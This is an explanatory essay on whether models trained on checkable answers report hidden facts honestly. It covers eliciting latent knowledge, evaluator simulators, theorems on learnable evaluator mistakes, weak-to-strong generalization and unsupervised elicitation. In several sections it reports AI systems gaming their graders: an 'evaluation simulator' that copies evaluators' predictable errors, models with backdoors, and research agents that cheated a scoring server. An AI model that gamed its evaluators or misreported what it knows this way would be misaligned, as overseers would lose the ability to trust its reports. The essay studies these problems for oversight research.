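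Suppose the chief engineer is the judge, and a team of helpers assisting the engineers is the overseer. She hears that the team estimates the crack in pump 212 at 3 mm and that a reasonable ascription to the model gives 8 mm. The condition requires her to expect 3 mm. If she would expect 7 mm, because the model has a good record, the condition fails, and the model has information that the team has not absorbed. The team meets the condition only if it has already taken the model's evidence into account well enough that hearing of the disagreement doesn't change her estimate. An overseer that meets the condition against every computation, using somewhat more resources for larger ones, is *ascription universal*. The definition leaves open whether HCH, the idealised tree of humans, is ascription universal.

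The definition uses a judge because requiring E₁ to be more accurate about everything would set a standard no reasoner can meet. Even learning a true fact moves some estimates the wrong way. For example, an engineer who correctly learns that pump 31 is running hot may raise her estimate of its crack when the real cause is a bearing. Christiano also considered comparing what the two reasoners know, but he had no workable definition of knowledge. So he settled for trust, which the chief engineer can test even for pumps that nobody will ever open.

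The drawback is that the verdict depends on the judge. If she knows that a crane dropped pump 212 during installation and the team doesn't, she won't defer to the team's estimate, and the team fails the test even against a model that has learned nothing about cracks. Christiano accepts that a universal overseer must know every fact the judge knows, and hopes for a better definition. A commenter raised the case of a random number that only the judge has thought of. Passing the test means only that the judge has no reason to expect the model to do better than the team. The team may still be wrong, and a badly informed judge may not expect the model to do better when she should.

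Another commenter objected that nobody can deduce an agent's beliefs from its outputs without first assuming how rational it is. Christiano responded by requiring the overseer to do better than the beliefs ascribed to the model by every reasonable method, which avoids having to decide which beliefs the model really holds. Silly ascriptions do no harm, since the judge wouldn't trust them. This seems a good reply, though it relies even more on the undefined word "reasonable".

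### What evaluators believe they are seeing

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) starts from the mistakes in human feedback. If an inspector praises a cracked pump because she believes it is sound, anyone who knows what she believed can infer from her rating that she values sound pumps.

The original example is a reviewer who overlooks a security flaw in a piece of code, and the same arithmetic applies to pump repair. Suppose an AI system repairs pumps and learns from an inspector's ratings. She gives 5 points for a running pump and subtracts 2 for noise and 10 for a crack, but nobody has told the system these weights. All three pumps below run.

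| Pump | Noisy? | Cracked? | Does she believe it is cracked? | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No | 3 |
| B | No | Yes | No | 5 |
| C | No | Yes | Yes | −5 |

From A and B alone, the system can work out that running is worth 5 and noise −2, but it can learn nothing about cracks because she believes neither pump has one. A weight of +10 for cracks would fit her ratings as well as −10. Adding pump C shows that the weight is −10, since −5 = 5 − 10, even though she is still wrong about B. But if the system assumed that she had noticed the crack in B, it would have to explain why two quiet, cracked, running pumps got ratings of 5 and −5.

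Lang and Forré's general formula for what the ratings leave open is

ambiguity = Λ(ker ℰ ∩ 𝒱).

ℰ and 𝒱 are different from the E and V above. ℰ turns a set of weights into ratings, using the features the inspector believes are present, and ker ℰ contains every set of weights that would make all those ratings zero. 𝒱 contains the weights the engineers consider possible beforehand. Λ turns weights into scores using the features actually present. With only A and B, ker ℰ contains every set that puts weight on cracks alone, so the true scores of cracked pumps could be anything. If the engineers already knew that the inspector minds a crack exactly five times as much as noise, 𝒱 would rule out all the alternatives, and they wouldn't need pump C.

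The theory assumes that someone knows Λ and ℰ. It can therefore recover how much the inspector minds cracks, but someone still has to supply the fact that pump B has one, which the engineers at the radioactive plant don't have. Lang and Forré suggest building approximate versions of Λ and ℰ from the internal representations of large pretrained models. The hidden knowledge would then still come from a model, and the engineers would need some reason to trust it.

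### When the model has no such concept

So far the pump model has contained a quantity that tracks crack length, but training on breakdowns doesn't guarantee this. Cracks and worn bearings both cause breakdowns, so the model might combine them into a single number for "looseness". This number could be 0.4 for a shaft with an 8 mm crack and a good bearing, and also 0.4 for a shaft with a 2 mm crack and a badly worn bearing. If nothing else in the model distinguishes the two cases, an engineer who asks for the crack length is asking about something the model doesn't represent.

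Friedl and colleagues set this case aside by assuming that the model's picture of the world has the same variables as the world. They say it is unclear what an honest answer would be about a variable that has no counterpart in that picture. Usable information is still defined, because the engineers choose Y. A reading of 0.4 narrows the crack to two lengths, which may be useful. But the engineers can't tell from this number why the answer is incomplete, and a partly learned concept of cracks could give the same result.

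Christiano treats the problem as a search for *bridging hypotheses*, which connect a model's internal quantities to facts that people have words for. His extreme case is a program that simulates every atom in a room with Alice and Bob in it. The program might count as having extensive beliefs about them, but an overseer would first have to find Alice among the atoms. A bridging hypothesis gains support when it explains things that the overseer had no other explanation for. For example, "Multiply this quantity by 20 to get the crack length in millimetres" would gain support if the quantity never fell, since cracks don't heal. Worn bearings don't heal either, though, so the same evidence fits the looseness model, and the overseer would need an observation that distinguishes the two. Christiano hopes, but does not prove, that finding the bridge will not be much harder than finding the model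 was, because a model that predicts familiar facts must already encode part of the connection.

Lang and Forré give a precise condition under which translation works. A *linear ontology translation* is a fixed set of weighted sums that turns the model's features into the human's features in every possible situation. Their method also requires the same sums to turn the model's account of the inspector's beliefs into her actual beliefs, including her mistakes. They were encouraged by sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a language model's internal state as a weighted combination of features that people can often interpret. A looseness score has no such translation, because no formula, linear or otherwise, can turn the same score of 0.4 into 8 mm for one pump and 2 mm for another.

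| Framework | Relative to whom? | What is limited? | Does training enter? | If model and human concepts differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent variables (Friedl and colleagues) | Whoever asks the question, at a given decision | What they observe; everyone reasons perfectly | Yes, the score may use only what developers observe | Undefined, since the variables are shared |
| Usable information (Xu and colleagues) | An observer with a fixed set of prediction rules | The rules available | No | Still measurable, if someone has true values of Y |
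| Universality (Christiano) | A judge who compares overseer and model | The size of the computation and of the overseer | Not in the definition, though an overseer may inspect the training run | The overseer must find a bridging hypothesis |
| Belief models (Lang and Forré) | A human evaluator | What the evaluator sees and understands | Indirectly, through what ratings reveal about the right score | Works if a suitable linear translation exists |

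For the radioactive plant, the causal diagram shows that the engineers can't include the crack in the training score, but not how well they could infer it. Usable information would quantify how much they could infer, but only after they had measured some cracks. Universality would let the chief engineer determine whether she could rely on the team instead of the model, if she could list the reasonable ascriptions. The belief model would show what the inspector's ratings reveal about her preferences, but not whether the AI system knows which pumps are cracked.

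None of the four defines "simplest model", which Christiano needed for transfer. Friedl and colleagues come closest, because their framework includes the step from a training strategy to a trained agent. They require the agent to be *robustly capable*, meaning that it does as well as possible however conditions change. Several agents can meet that standard on the training data and still answer the question about the crack differently. The framework allows for a training method that favors one of them, but doesn't specify which one real training would produce.

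## Why training on checkable answers may not produce honest reports on the rest

The engineers at the radioactive plant want the pump model to describe cracks in words. Suppose they start from a larger model trained on years of sensor readings, breakdowns and maintenance reports, which can forecast both what the sensors will show and what the engineers will write about a pump. Christiano calls this model M. It answers only questions that people can check. The engineers then train M further on questions and answers, hoping to get what Christiano calls M*, an *honest reporter* that answers each question with what the model internally represents as true. M* would keep everything in M and add the parts that turn an internal value of 0.4 into "the crack is 8 mm long".

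This "last mile" makes M* more complicated than M, so the engineers need a score that penalises M. This is easy because M neither reports crack lengths nor makes up believable ones, since either would take extra machinery. M fails if the engineers require answers that are correct where they can check them, and plausible and consistent elsewhere.

Christiano worries most about the *evaluation simulator*, which answers every question by predicting which answer the engineers will mark correct. The engineers do mark the answers, so this prediction is checkable, and M can already make it from what it has learned about engineers.

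In the invented example below, an answer gets a loss of 0 if it matches the engineers' verdict and 1 if it doesn't. The engineers can see breakdowns directly but not cracks, so they judge cracks from the readings and assume that a quiet pump has an uncracked shaft.

| Question | Truth | Engineers' verdict | M | Honest reporter | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will pump 140 break down tomorrow? | Yes | Yes | Yes (0) | Yes (0) | Yes (0) |
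| Does pump 212, which vibrates heavily, have a crack over 5 mm? | Yes | Yes | No answer (1) | Yes (0) | Yes (0) |
| Does pump 87, which runs quietly, have a crack over 5 mm? | Yes | No | No answer (1) | Yes (1) | No (0) |
| Total loss | | | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The honest reporter and the simulator both have a loss of 0 when pump 87 is left out, so their losses don't distinguish them. Including pump 87 gives the simulator the lower loss, even though the model inside the simulator represents the crack.

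### Checking answers against each other

The engineers could also ask when the crack in pump 87 will reach 20 mm and whether the shaft needs replacing. The simulator would give the most believable story, which is that there is no crack, it will never reach 20 mm, and the shaft is fine. Christiano admits that consistency checks and long answers complicate his argument, but he still thinks a model that can predict what people will check can be turned into one that passes the checks.

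In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano and colleagues consider comparing a reporter's answers across different cases. Suppose two pumps have nearly identical readings, but one also has a visible oil leak that reveals its crack. A reporter that mentions a crack only in the leaking pump looks suspicious. If the engineers choose the comparisons at random, a simulator has to allow for an enormous number of possible combinations, and answering honestly might take less computation. But a simulator could also learn to look consistent on any test people can apply. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some such strategy always exists, because otherwise people could work out what is true from consistency alone, whereas they usually need to prefer simple theories as well. They consider this argument far from conclusive.

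Another idea is to question two models that can't communicate and reward them for giving matching answers, in the hope that the truth is the easiest answer to agree on. Christiano thought this was unlikely to work. One likely problem is that two models trained by the same engineers could just as easily match by saying what those engineers would believe. He was more interested in variants, such as consistency checks between versions of a model from different points in training.

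### Which program is simpler

When two programs have the same loss, which one training produces depends on the kind of program it tends to find. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites findings that networks learn simpler functions earlier in training. Christiano argued that the simulator may be simpler, because one substitution handles every question, while the honest reporter needs new mechanisms to explain inaccessible facts. For the pumps, the honest reporter could need separate translations for cracks, bearings, seals and everything else the engineers might ask about.

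The 2021 report makes the comparison less one-sided. In its analysis, the simulator has to contain a full model of how people reason from observations to conclusions, while the honest reporter only has to specify how each human concept appears in the predictor, so a penalty on complexity could favour honesty. But the simulator's size depends only on the people it imitates, whereas the honest reporter may grow with the predictor. Translating the pump model may take a single multiplication, but translating a predictor that tracked every atom in the shaft would take far more, and Christiano and colleagues see no obvious upper limit on how complicated such translations could become.

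The two accounts differ on whether the simulator needs its own model of the engineers. If it can reuse the one inside M, it needs little more than the substitution, and the honest reporter is simpler only when translation is very short. Reuse seems plausible for large language models because they learn from a great deal of human writing, but the argument doesn't establish that real training works this way.

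### Charging for computation

The simulator may be shorter to describe but take longer to run. Christiano pointed out that it first works out what is true and then what to say, so reporting the truth would take slightly less computation, provided that honest answers get the best score. He didn't see how to exploit this. He thought that preferring the simplest model was an important and useful rule, and that replacing it with a preference for the model that needs the least computation would make the resulting systems less competitive.

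One way around this is to keep the predictor fixed and penalize only the extra computation that produces the answers. The simulator must work through the engineers' whole chain of reasoning to answer even one question, while the honest reporter can look up a result that the predictor has already computed. Christiano and colleagues object that the training questions may be easy for people. Imitating people would then take a fixed amount of computation, and translating from a large enough predictor would take more. They consider this counterexample weaker than their others, since a training set with hard enough questions might give the honest reporter a lasting advantage.

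Another proposal is to penalise answers that depend on the last things the predictor computes. The pump model works out the state of the shaft on the way to forecasting the readings, so an honest reporter can stop early, while a simulator has to wait for the readings that the engineers will see. This fails when the engineers' belief is settled first. Suppose the vibration sensor has jammed at a normal reading. The model can predict at once that the engineers will think the shaft is sound, before it has worked out whether a crack will grow. A reporter that stops as soon as it has settled *either* the truth or the engineers' belief runs faster than an honest one, and it reports a sound shaft even when a crack will grow.

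An honest reporter also depends on the details of one particular predictor, whereas a simulator needs only the predicted readings and so would work with almost any predictor. The engineers could penalise reporters that work with many predictors, but a simulator could avoid the penalty by checking that it is attached to the expected predictor and outputting nonsense otherwise. This check is simple if the predictor has a short description. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which follow up the 2021 report, discuss a related idea: rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, or vary more with the predictor's internal state. A simulator can earn this reward by using the internal state as a random seed to choose among the stories that fit the observations, so that its answers depend on the model's internals without conveying what they represent.

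### Starting with weak models

A weak model may not understand its graders well enough to simulate them. A model that tried would then score worse than one that reported honestly, so early training could produce honesty. Christiano saw an intuitive gap between giving an answer because the model believes it and giving it because it will be rewarded. If training changes the model in small steps, an honest model might never cross that gap. He was "generally pretty scared" of such approaches, because they seemed brittle and people tend to become optimistic about them before anyone can test them.

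Christiano was somewhat more hopeful about using each version of a model to help check the next. An honest March model could examine the answers of the slightly more capable April model, which would make false reports easier to catch than if only engineers read them. This depends on the March model being honest and the gap in capability being small. He thought this approach could be part of a solution if researchers could also understand, even crudely, what the model was doing internally. But in 2020 he knew of no concrete proposal for understanding a model well enough to tell honest answers from strategic ones.

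The engineers might instead try to keep the model ignorant of how they mark answers. Christiano dismissed this as security by obscurity, which is likely to fail as models learn more about their own situation. He preferred to rely on randomness hidden from the model, or on a checker too capable for the model to simulate. For example, the engineers could open 12 of the factory's 400 pumps at random and mark only the answers about those 12. If the model can't predict which pumps they will open, its best strategy is to give its real estimate for all 400. A simulator would then be honest too, as long as every pump has some chance of being opened. This doesn't help in the radioactive plant, where there is no chance that anyone will open a pump.

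### When the markers are wrong

Mistakes matter more than ties because the simulator can get a lower loss by copying them, as it does with the engineers' mistake on pump 87. This works only if the mistakes are predictable. If the engineers misread one verdict in twenty at random, no model can predict which one, so honest answers still have the best expected score. If they always pass quiet pumps, the model can learn the rule.

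Christiano and colleagues think training can still favour the honest reporter if the markers make a few systematic errors, although the argument above implies that they must make none. Suppose a training method adds a penalty that raises the simulator's loss by 0.002 per question relative to the honest reporter's. If the markers make a predictable mistake on 1 question in 1,000, copying the mistakes lowers the simulator's loss by only 0.001 per question, so training still favours the honest reporter. At 1 in 100, copying lowers it by 0.01, and training favours the simulator. The tolerable error rate therefore depends on how strongly the method favours honesty on perfect data, and nobody yet has a method known to favour honesty even then.

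There are also ways to reduce the errors.

- The engineers can penalise an answer only when it is clearly worse than an alternative. Arbitrary choices in how they word their own answers then stop giving the simulator an advantage.
- A second AI system can point out ways in which a verdict might be wrong, and the engineers can leave doubtful cases unmarked. This may turn many cases into "not sure", which is acceptable if enough confident ones remain.
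- A method that learns the honest reporter from 10,000 examples can tolerate any error rate well below 1 in 10,000. But some ways of learning from fewer examples, such as sharing weights between the predictor and the reporter, might themselves favour the simulator.

The engineers could also create cases where someone knows more than the readings show. Before a pump goes into the radioactive plant, a technician could cut a notch of known depth into its shaft and keep it secret from the colleagues who watch the sensors. If the technician grades the model's answers, a model that imitates those colleagues will sometimes be marked wrong. Christiano and colleagues describe a similar strategy, in which a person secretly tampers with a security system and then labels what happened. Their counterexample is a reporter that imitates an ideally thorough engineer, who considers every kind of damage people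 know about. It would find all the notches but still miss damage caused by a mechanism no person understands.

### The 2026 theorems

Friedl and colleagues turn much of this into mathematics, using the causal diagrams described earlier. Let Y be the true answer, E the evaluator's verdict, and Pa(D) everything the model sees when it answers. The training score is 1 if the answer equals E and 0 otherwise. The evaluator makes *learnable mistakes* if, for some question under some training condition,

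the most probable value of E given Pa(D) ≠ the most probable value of Y given Pa(D).

For pump 87, the model might estimate a 70 percent chance of a crack and a 90 percent chance that the engineers will say "no crack". The answer "crack" then has an expected score of 0.1, and "no crack" has 0.9. By the first theorem, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent (one that always gets the best possible expected score) is dishonest and simulates the evaluator. The result holds for almost all diagrams in which the best way of answering changes with conditions and the model's answer affects only its score. The second requirement would fail if a reported crack led the engineers to shut a pump down.

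The conclusion is narrower than the word "simulator" may suggest. In the detailed version, the agent needs to be optimal only under training conditions, and the proof concerns its answers to questions that the evaluator predictably gets wrong. An agent could learn those mistakes as exceptions and report honestly elsewhere, though that program may be more complicated. Real training also stops short of the optimum, which leaves room for the small error rates that Christiano and colleagues hope to tolerate.

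The second theorem covers training in which the evaluator makes no mistakes. Suppose the engineers train the model only in an ordinary plant where they can open every pump, so every verdict is correct. They then use it in the radioactive plant, where their verdicts would rest on readings and would sometimes be wrong. Friedl and colleagues prove that training may still produce the simulator if the evaluator would make mistakes under at least one condition outside training and the training strategy is *indifferent* between robustly capable agents.

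The proof compares an agent that aims to give the answer most likely to be true with one that aims to match the evaluator's verdict. While every verdict is correct, both agents give the same answers and get a perfect score. Their answers differ only when the evaluator starts making mistakes, after training has ended.

The theorem depends mainly on the assumption of indifference. Friedl and colleagues define a strategy as indifferent between two agents if, *for all the developers know*, it may output either. A method that always produced the honest reporter for reasons nobody understood would still count as indifferent. So the theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty but doesn't establish how likely training is to produce the simulator. Ordinary training might produce honest reporters nearly always or almost never. Experiments on transfer provide evidence about this for facts that researchers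 can check. The theorem also doesn't apply to a training method known to reliably favour honest agents over other capable ones, whether through penalties like those above or by examining the model's internal representations, though its proof doesn't show that any such method exists. In 2021, Christiano put the chance that the problem can be solved even in the worst case at perhaps 50 percent.

Economists can already design rules that reward honesty. In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, for example, bidders do best by bidding what the object is worth to them. Friedl and colleagues explain why using such rules in training doesn't guarantee honest reports. Bidders already have fixed preferences, and the winner receives the object every time. Training, by contrast, shapes what the model pursues, and the model then has to answer honestly in situations where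 no reward follows. The −log penalty from the lease example also rewards honest probabilities, but calculating it requires knowing the true outcome.

### Describing the evaluator to the model

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes using a model's tendency to fit its evaluators. Each training example describes how good its evaluator was, and users then ask the trained model for answers suited to a better evaluator. The engineers could label some verdicts "judged from readings" and others "judged after opening the pump", then request the second kind for the radioactive plant. A simulator that took the label at face value would give its best estimate of the real crack.

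In a small test, a language model had to judge whether a user's one-digit sum was right. The reward partly favoured agreeing with the user, and a label stated how strongly, from 33 to 100 percent. After training, the researchers set the label to 0 percent, which the model had never seen. It approved 21.6 percent of wrong sums, compared with 47.9 percent for a model trained without labels, and its accuracy rose from 51.5 to 73.8 percent. These figures are averages over nine training runs, of which six learned to follow the label and three stayed as agreeable as before. In another test, on political writing, a model trained on slanted articles with labels gave even-handed answers 64.8 percent of the time, compared with 49.8 percent without labels. The same model scored 82.0 percent before it was trained on any slanted articles.

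The paper raises the objection that a model may not believe in an evaluator that doesn't exist. If a model understands that nobody can enter the plant, it might find a request for a verdict "after opening the pump" implausible and answer as it would for the engineers who are actually there. The researchers expect models to take such labels somewhat seriously but are uncertain. Their experiment with sums can't settle the question, because anyone can add two digits and see whether the model was honest.

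## Experiments on whether truthful answers carry over to unchecked questions

The theorems of Friedl and colleagues do not establish how often ordinary training produces an honest reporter. Researchers have tried to measure this by withholding from the model correct answers that they already have. They train it on poor labels, on easy questions only, or without labels, and then check its answers to other questions against the correct ones.

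The experimenters have an answer key, so the information was already accessible to them. They can use the key to detect a model that copies a poor supervisor, but not one that predicts what a well-informed person would write in the key, because that model gets full marks just as an honest reporter does.

### Weak supervisors and strong students

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the human supervisor with a small language model. They trained it on true answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. Then they trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. For comparison they trained another copy of the large model on the true answers, which gives a ceiling. Their measure is the *performance gap recovered* (PGR), which in the notation of *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) is

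PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak).

If the small model is right on 60 percent of the test questions, the student on 75 percent and the ceiling model on 90 percent, the PGR is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5. A student that gave the same answer as the small model on every question would score 60 percent, for a PGR of 0. The PGR doesn't show how large the gap is. Scores of 60, 61 and 62 percent also give 0.5, although the student is only one percentage point better than the small model.

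The models came from the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude in training computation. Students beat their supervisors in nearly every setting, but the margins varied widely. On 22 language benchmarks converted to yes-or-no questions, the largest students often had a PGR above 0.5. On chess puzzles, PGR was close to 0 with the smallest supervisors and above 0.4 when supervisor and student were close in size. On reward modelling, the task of predicting which ChatGPT replies people prefer, it was usually about 0.1.

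Burns and colleagues then added a term to the loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own prediction, even when that prediction differs from the label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language benchmarks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8, but it slightly hurt small students. On chess, training through two models of intermediate size, each labelling data for the next, improved results. This resembles Christiano's idea of using each version of a model to check its successor. Intermediate models helped little on the language benchmarks and not at all on reward modelling.

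A perfect simulator of the supervisor would have had a PGR of 0, so these students were not perfect simulators, but they did copy some of the supervisor's mistakes. If a supervisor is right on 70 percent of yes-or-no questions, a student that always answers correctly will agree with it on exactly 70 percent. A student that agrees on 80 percent must have repeated at least a third of the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. When the gap between the models was large, the student's true accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as the student fitted the supervisor's labels more closely. Stopping at the best moment would have added about 0.15 to the PGR on the language benchmarks, but finding that moment requires the correct answers.

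More encouragingly, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did. Initial tests with different kinds of error suggest a reason, since students generalised better when the errors were harder to imitate. That fits the theorem about learnable mistakes. But the result may not hold when humans are the supervisors, because these students had not been trained to predict the errors of small language models, whereas models trained on human writing have had extensive practice at predicting people. Burns and colleagues warn that this difference may have inflated their results.

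"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" raises a second worry, called pretraining leakage. The student had probably seen questions much like the benchmark's, with good answers, in its original training text. For the largest models, five correctly labelled examples in the prompt often worked about as well as further training, so the ability to do the tasks was already mostly in place. In one test, AlexNet, an old image classifier, supervised a newer network that had learned from images without any class labels, and the student still did much better than AlexNet. This was only a partial check because, although the student had never seen the labels, the classes were ordinary ones that people can recognise.

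Much of the later work tries to explain why a student can outperform its teacher. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) argues that the gain grows with the student's disagreement with the teacher, which roughly means that it grows as the student simulates the teacher less. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove for simple models that a student can learn a task's easy features from its teacher and get the hard ones from its own earlier training. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) suggests that the student improves because it and the teacher know different things, which could let a student with 60 percent accuracy learn from a teacher with 70 percent and reach 75. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) argues that the effect requires pretraining, though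 its proof uses a much simplified model of pretraining. If these accounts are right, weak labels mostly pick out knowledge the student already has. That would help with the pump model only if the labels can pick out "crack".

It is unclear how the effect changes as the gap between supervisor and student widens. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) reports that performance gap recovered (PGR) fell steadily as the supervisor got weaker relative to the student's ceiling. Burns and colleagues found that it fell with student size on chess but rose on language benchmarks.

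The highest scores so far come from AI agents. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two people spent a week tuning four known methods on a pair of small open models and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem for five days, 800 hours in all, and reached 0.97. Their best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, two tasks the agents hadn't worked on. It brought no statistically significant improvement when the researchers applied it to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system.

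During the search, a server returned the PGR of every method the agents tried, and computing a PGR requires the true answers. So although the student learned from weak labels, the true answers helped the agents choose its training method. Some agents also cheated. One ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to pick the most common answer to each maths problem, because that answer was usually right. The researchers caught this and disqualified the entry. At the radioactive plant, nobody could run such a server, and it would be harder to tell a good method from a trick.

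### From easy questions to hard ones

The engineers could collect good labels on easy questions instead of accepting bad labels on hard ones. They might train the pump model on cracks so large that any technician can infer them from the readings, and hope that it also reports subtle cracks.

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024), the language model Llama-2-70b answered hard test questions about as well after seeing easy examples in its prompt as after seeing hard ones. There was no difference on two collections of exam-style questions. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, easy examples seemed to help less with hard questions, but they helped as much as hard examples when the test covered every difficulty level. The paper again attributes these results to the model having learned the material in pretraining.

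*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) reports less encouraging results from training a smaller maths model, Llemma-7b, on easy problems only, hard problems only, or both. Performance dropped from easy to hard and from hard to easy, and training on both gave the best results on the full test. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) describes a continuing dispute, with some studies finding that hard data generalises better, and attributes part of it to crude divisions into "easy" and "hard". *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, reports that easy-to-hard training doesn't work very well when the two sets of questions differ a lot.

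A model that simulated an ordinary person would probably have failed many of the hard questions, but one that simulated the expert who wrote them would have passed, so the scores can't distinguish simulating an expert from answering honestly. Exam questions are hard because few people know the answers, whereas questions about the cracks in the radioactive plant are hard because nobody does.

### Labels without a supervisor

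Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), a method that uses no supervisor. A pretrained model labels its own training data, looking for labels that fit together. For example, it might mark solutions to maths problems as true or false.

1. The algorithm gives about eight solutions random labels.
2. It picks another solution and has the model predict the label, with all the labels so far in the prompt as examples.
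3. It repairs contradictions, such as two different answers to one problem both marked true.
4. It scores the new set of labels. If the score went up, it keeps the change. If the score went down, it usually rejects the change, and does so more often for larger drops and later in the search.

It can return to earlier labels, so the random ones get corrected along the way. The researchers then train the model on the final set. The score is

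U = α·P − I,

where P adds up the log-probability that the model gives to each label when it sees all the others, I counts the contradictions, and α (50 at the start) sets the balance between them. Without I, the model can make every label predictable by giving them all the same value. On one of the tasks this nearly always happened.

The table gives the test accuracy, in percent, of Llama 3 models that Wen and colleagues trained on labels from different sources. For the helpfulness task, each reference label is one person's judgment, and each test answer is the majority vote of four people.

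| Task | Reference labels | Labels from GPT-4o | Labels from ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? | 78.1 | 75.1 | 77.0 |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 92.0 | 81.9 | 90.9 |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5 | 65.2 | 68.0 |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 80.5 | 77.0 | 79.7 |

The blog posts are the most interesting case because the model identified the bloggers' gender much better than people did. Five annotators got about 60 percent right, so a model simulating them would have scored about the same. The results on misconceptions are also evidence against the model simulating ordinary people, who believe many of them. Still, both sets of answers could be checked, because the bloggers had stated their gender and someone had written down the correct answers to the misconceptions. Both were also quite possibly in the pretraining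 text. Wen and colleagues consider such contamination less worrying than it sounds, but they couldn't rule it out for the Llama models.

They also used a variant of ICM to label 5,000 pairs of replies, then used those labels to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average it did as well as one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and coding.

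ICM can only find concepts that are *salient* to the model, meaning ones it readily uses to organise examples. Wen and colleagues built a task in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. The instructions didn't include this rule, and ICM did no better than guessing. The preference was arbitrary, so no method could have done well without a hint. Anthropic also notes that the basic algorithm doesn't work on long inputs, because it has to fit many examples into one prompt.

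The opposite problem, where a false concept is more salient than the true one, seems worse for oversight. Suppose the pump model can label 100 pumps by whether they are cracked, or by whether the engineers would think so. If it predicts each label from the rest with probability 0.9 under the first scheme and 0.95 under the second, P is 100 × ln 0.9 = −10.5 for the truth and 100 × ln 0.95 = −5.1 for the engineers' opinion. Neither set of labels contains a contradiction, so the method chooses the engineers' opinion, which has the higher P. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* makes the general point that its methods may fail where people hold consistent, salient beliefs that are wrong. It also reports that true labels gained an advantage when the training set grew from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, presumably because a larger set teaches the model new things as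 well as drawing out what it already knows.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 models in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They used a variant of ICM that needs less compute and several methods that read the model's activations, some of them trained on easy questions. When they added a character to the prompt who agreed with one of two maths solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Adding extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points. The researchers think the character's opinion had a larger effect because it was more salient. Nearly every method sorted political statements by political leaning, even when the prompt asked whether they were true.

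Most pumps are sound, just as most of the computer commands in one of the tests were safe. When 99 or 100 percent of the training examples were safe, every method that learned from them ranked safe commands above malicious ones less than 75 percent of the time, where guessing gives 50. A classifier trained only on which of two numbers is larger reached 87 percent with the 70-billion-parameter model, but only 67 percent with the 8-billion one. In the other test, Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no true answer, and the methods were about as confident on the opinions as on the maths. So if the pump model had only its "looseness" score, these methods might well give confident crack lengths anyway.

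The study didn't cover methods that retrain the model on the labels, so it doesn't directly test everything in the table above, and some of its datasets are artificial. But Canavan and colleagues could see these failures only because they had the correct answers, and they warn that in real use such failures would go unnoticed.

### Facts and traits that no training example stated

Training never requires the pump model to report a crack length. Language models can sometimes report facts that their training never required them to state. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned language models only on distances between a code-named city and well-known ones. When asked to name the city, a model could answer Paris without working through the distances in writing. Models trained on single coin flips could say whether the coin was biased, and models trained on inputs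 and outputs of a function could sometimes define it. The ability was unreliable, particularly for smaller models and complicated structures.

This is transfer in Christiano's sense. No one had labeled any statement about which city it was, so the model had no label to copy. The language model had already learned a great deal about Paris, including its name, whereas the network that failed to produce a law of gravitation had no language. A simulator that gave the answers of someone with an atlas would also have passed.

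Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me About Yourself*, ran a similar test on a model's own habits. They trained models on examples of risky economic choices, or of insecure code, that never described the behaviour. The models could then describe themselves as risk-seeking, or their code as insecure. Some could also tell that they had a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular cue is in the prompt, but by default they couldn't name the cue. That failure matters because an overseer would want to know the cue. The researchers had trained the habits into the models, so they knew every correct answer, and anyone who read the training examples could have given the same descriptions.

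Anthropic has since introduced *introspection adapters*, a technique for training a language model to report behaviours it learned in earlier training. Anthropic says this skill carries over to models trained in very different ways. Such training presumably needs examples of behaviours that people already know about, so it is again unclear whether a model trained to report those truthfully would also be truthful about behaviours nobody has identified.

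### Labels that describe the evaluator

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* tries to extend truthful answers to unchecked questions by giving the model a label that describes a better evaluator than any in training. As a control, the researchers shuffled the labels so that they no longer matched the evaluators. The model then approved 47.6 percent of wrong sums, almost the same as with no labels, and the gain in even-handed political writing disappeared, so the improvement came from what the labels meant.

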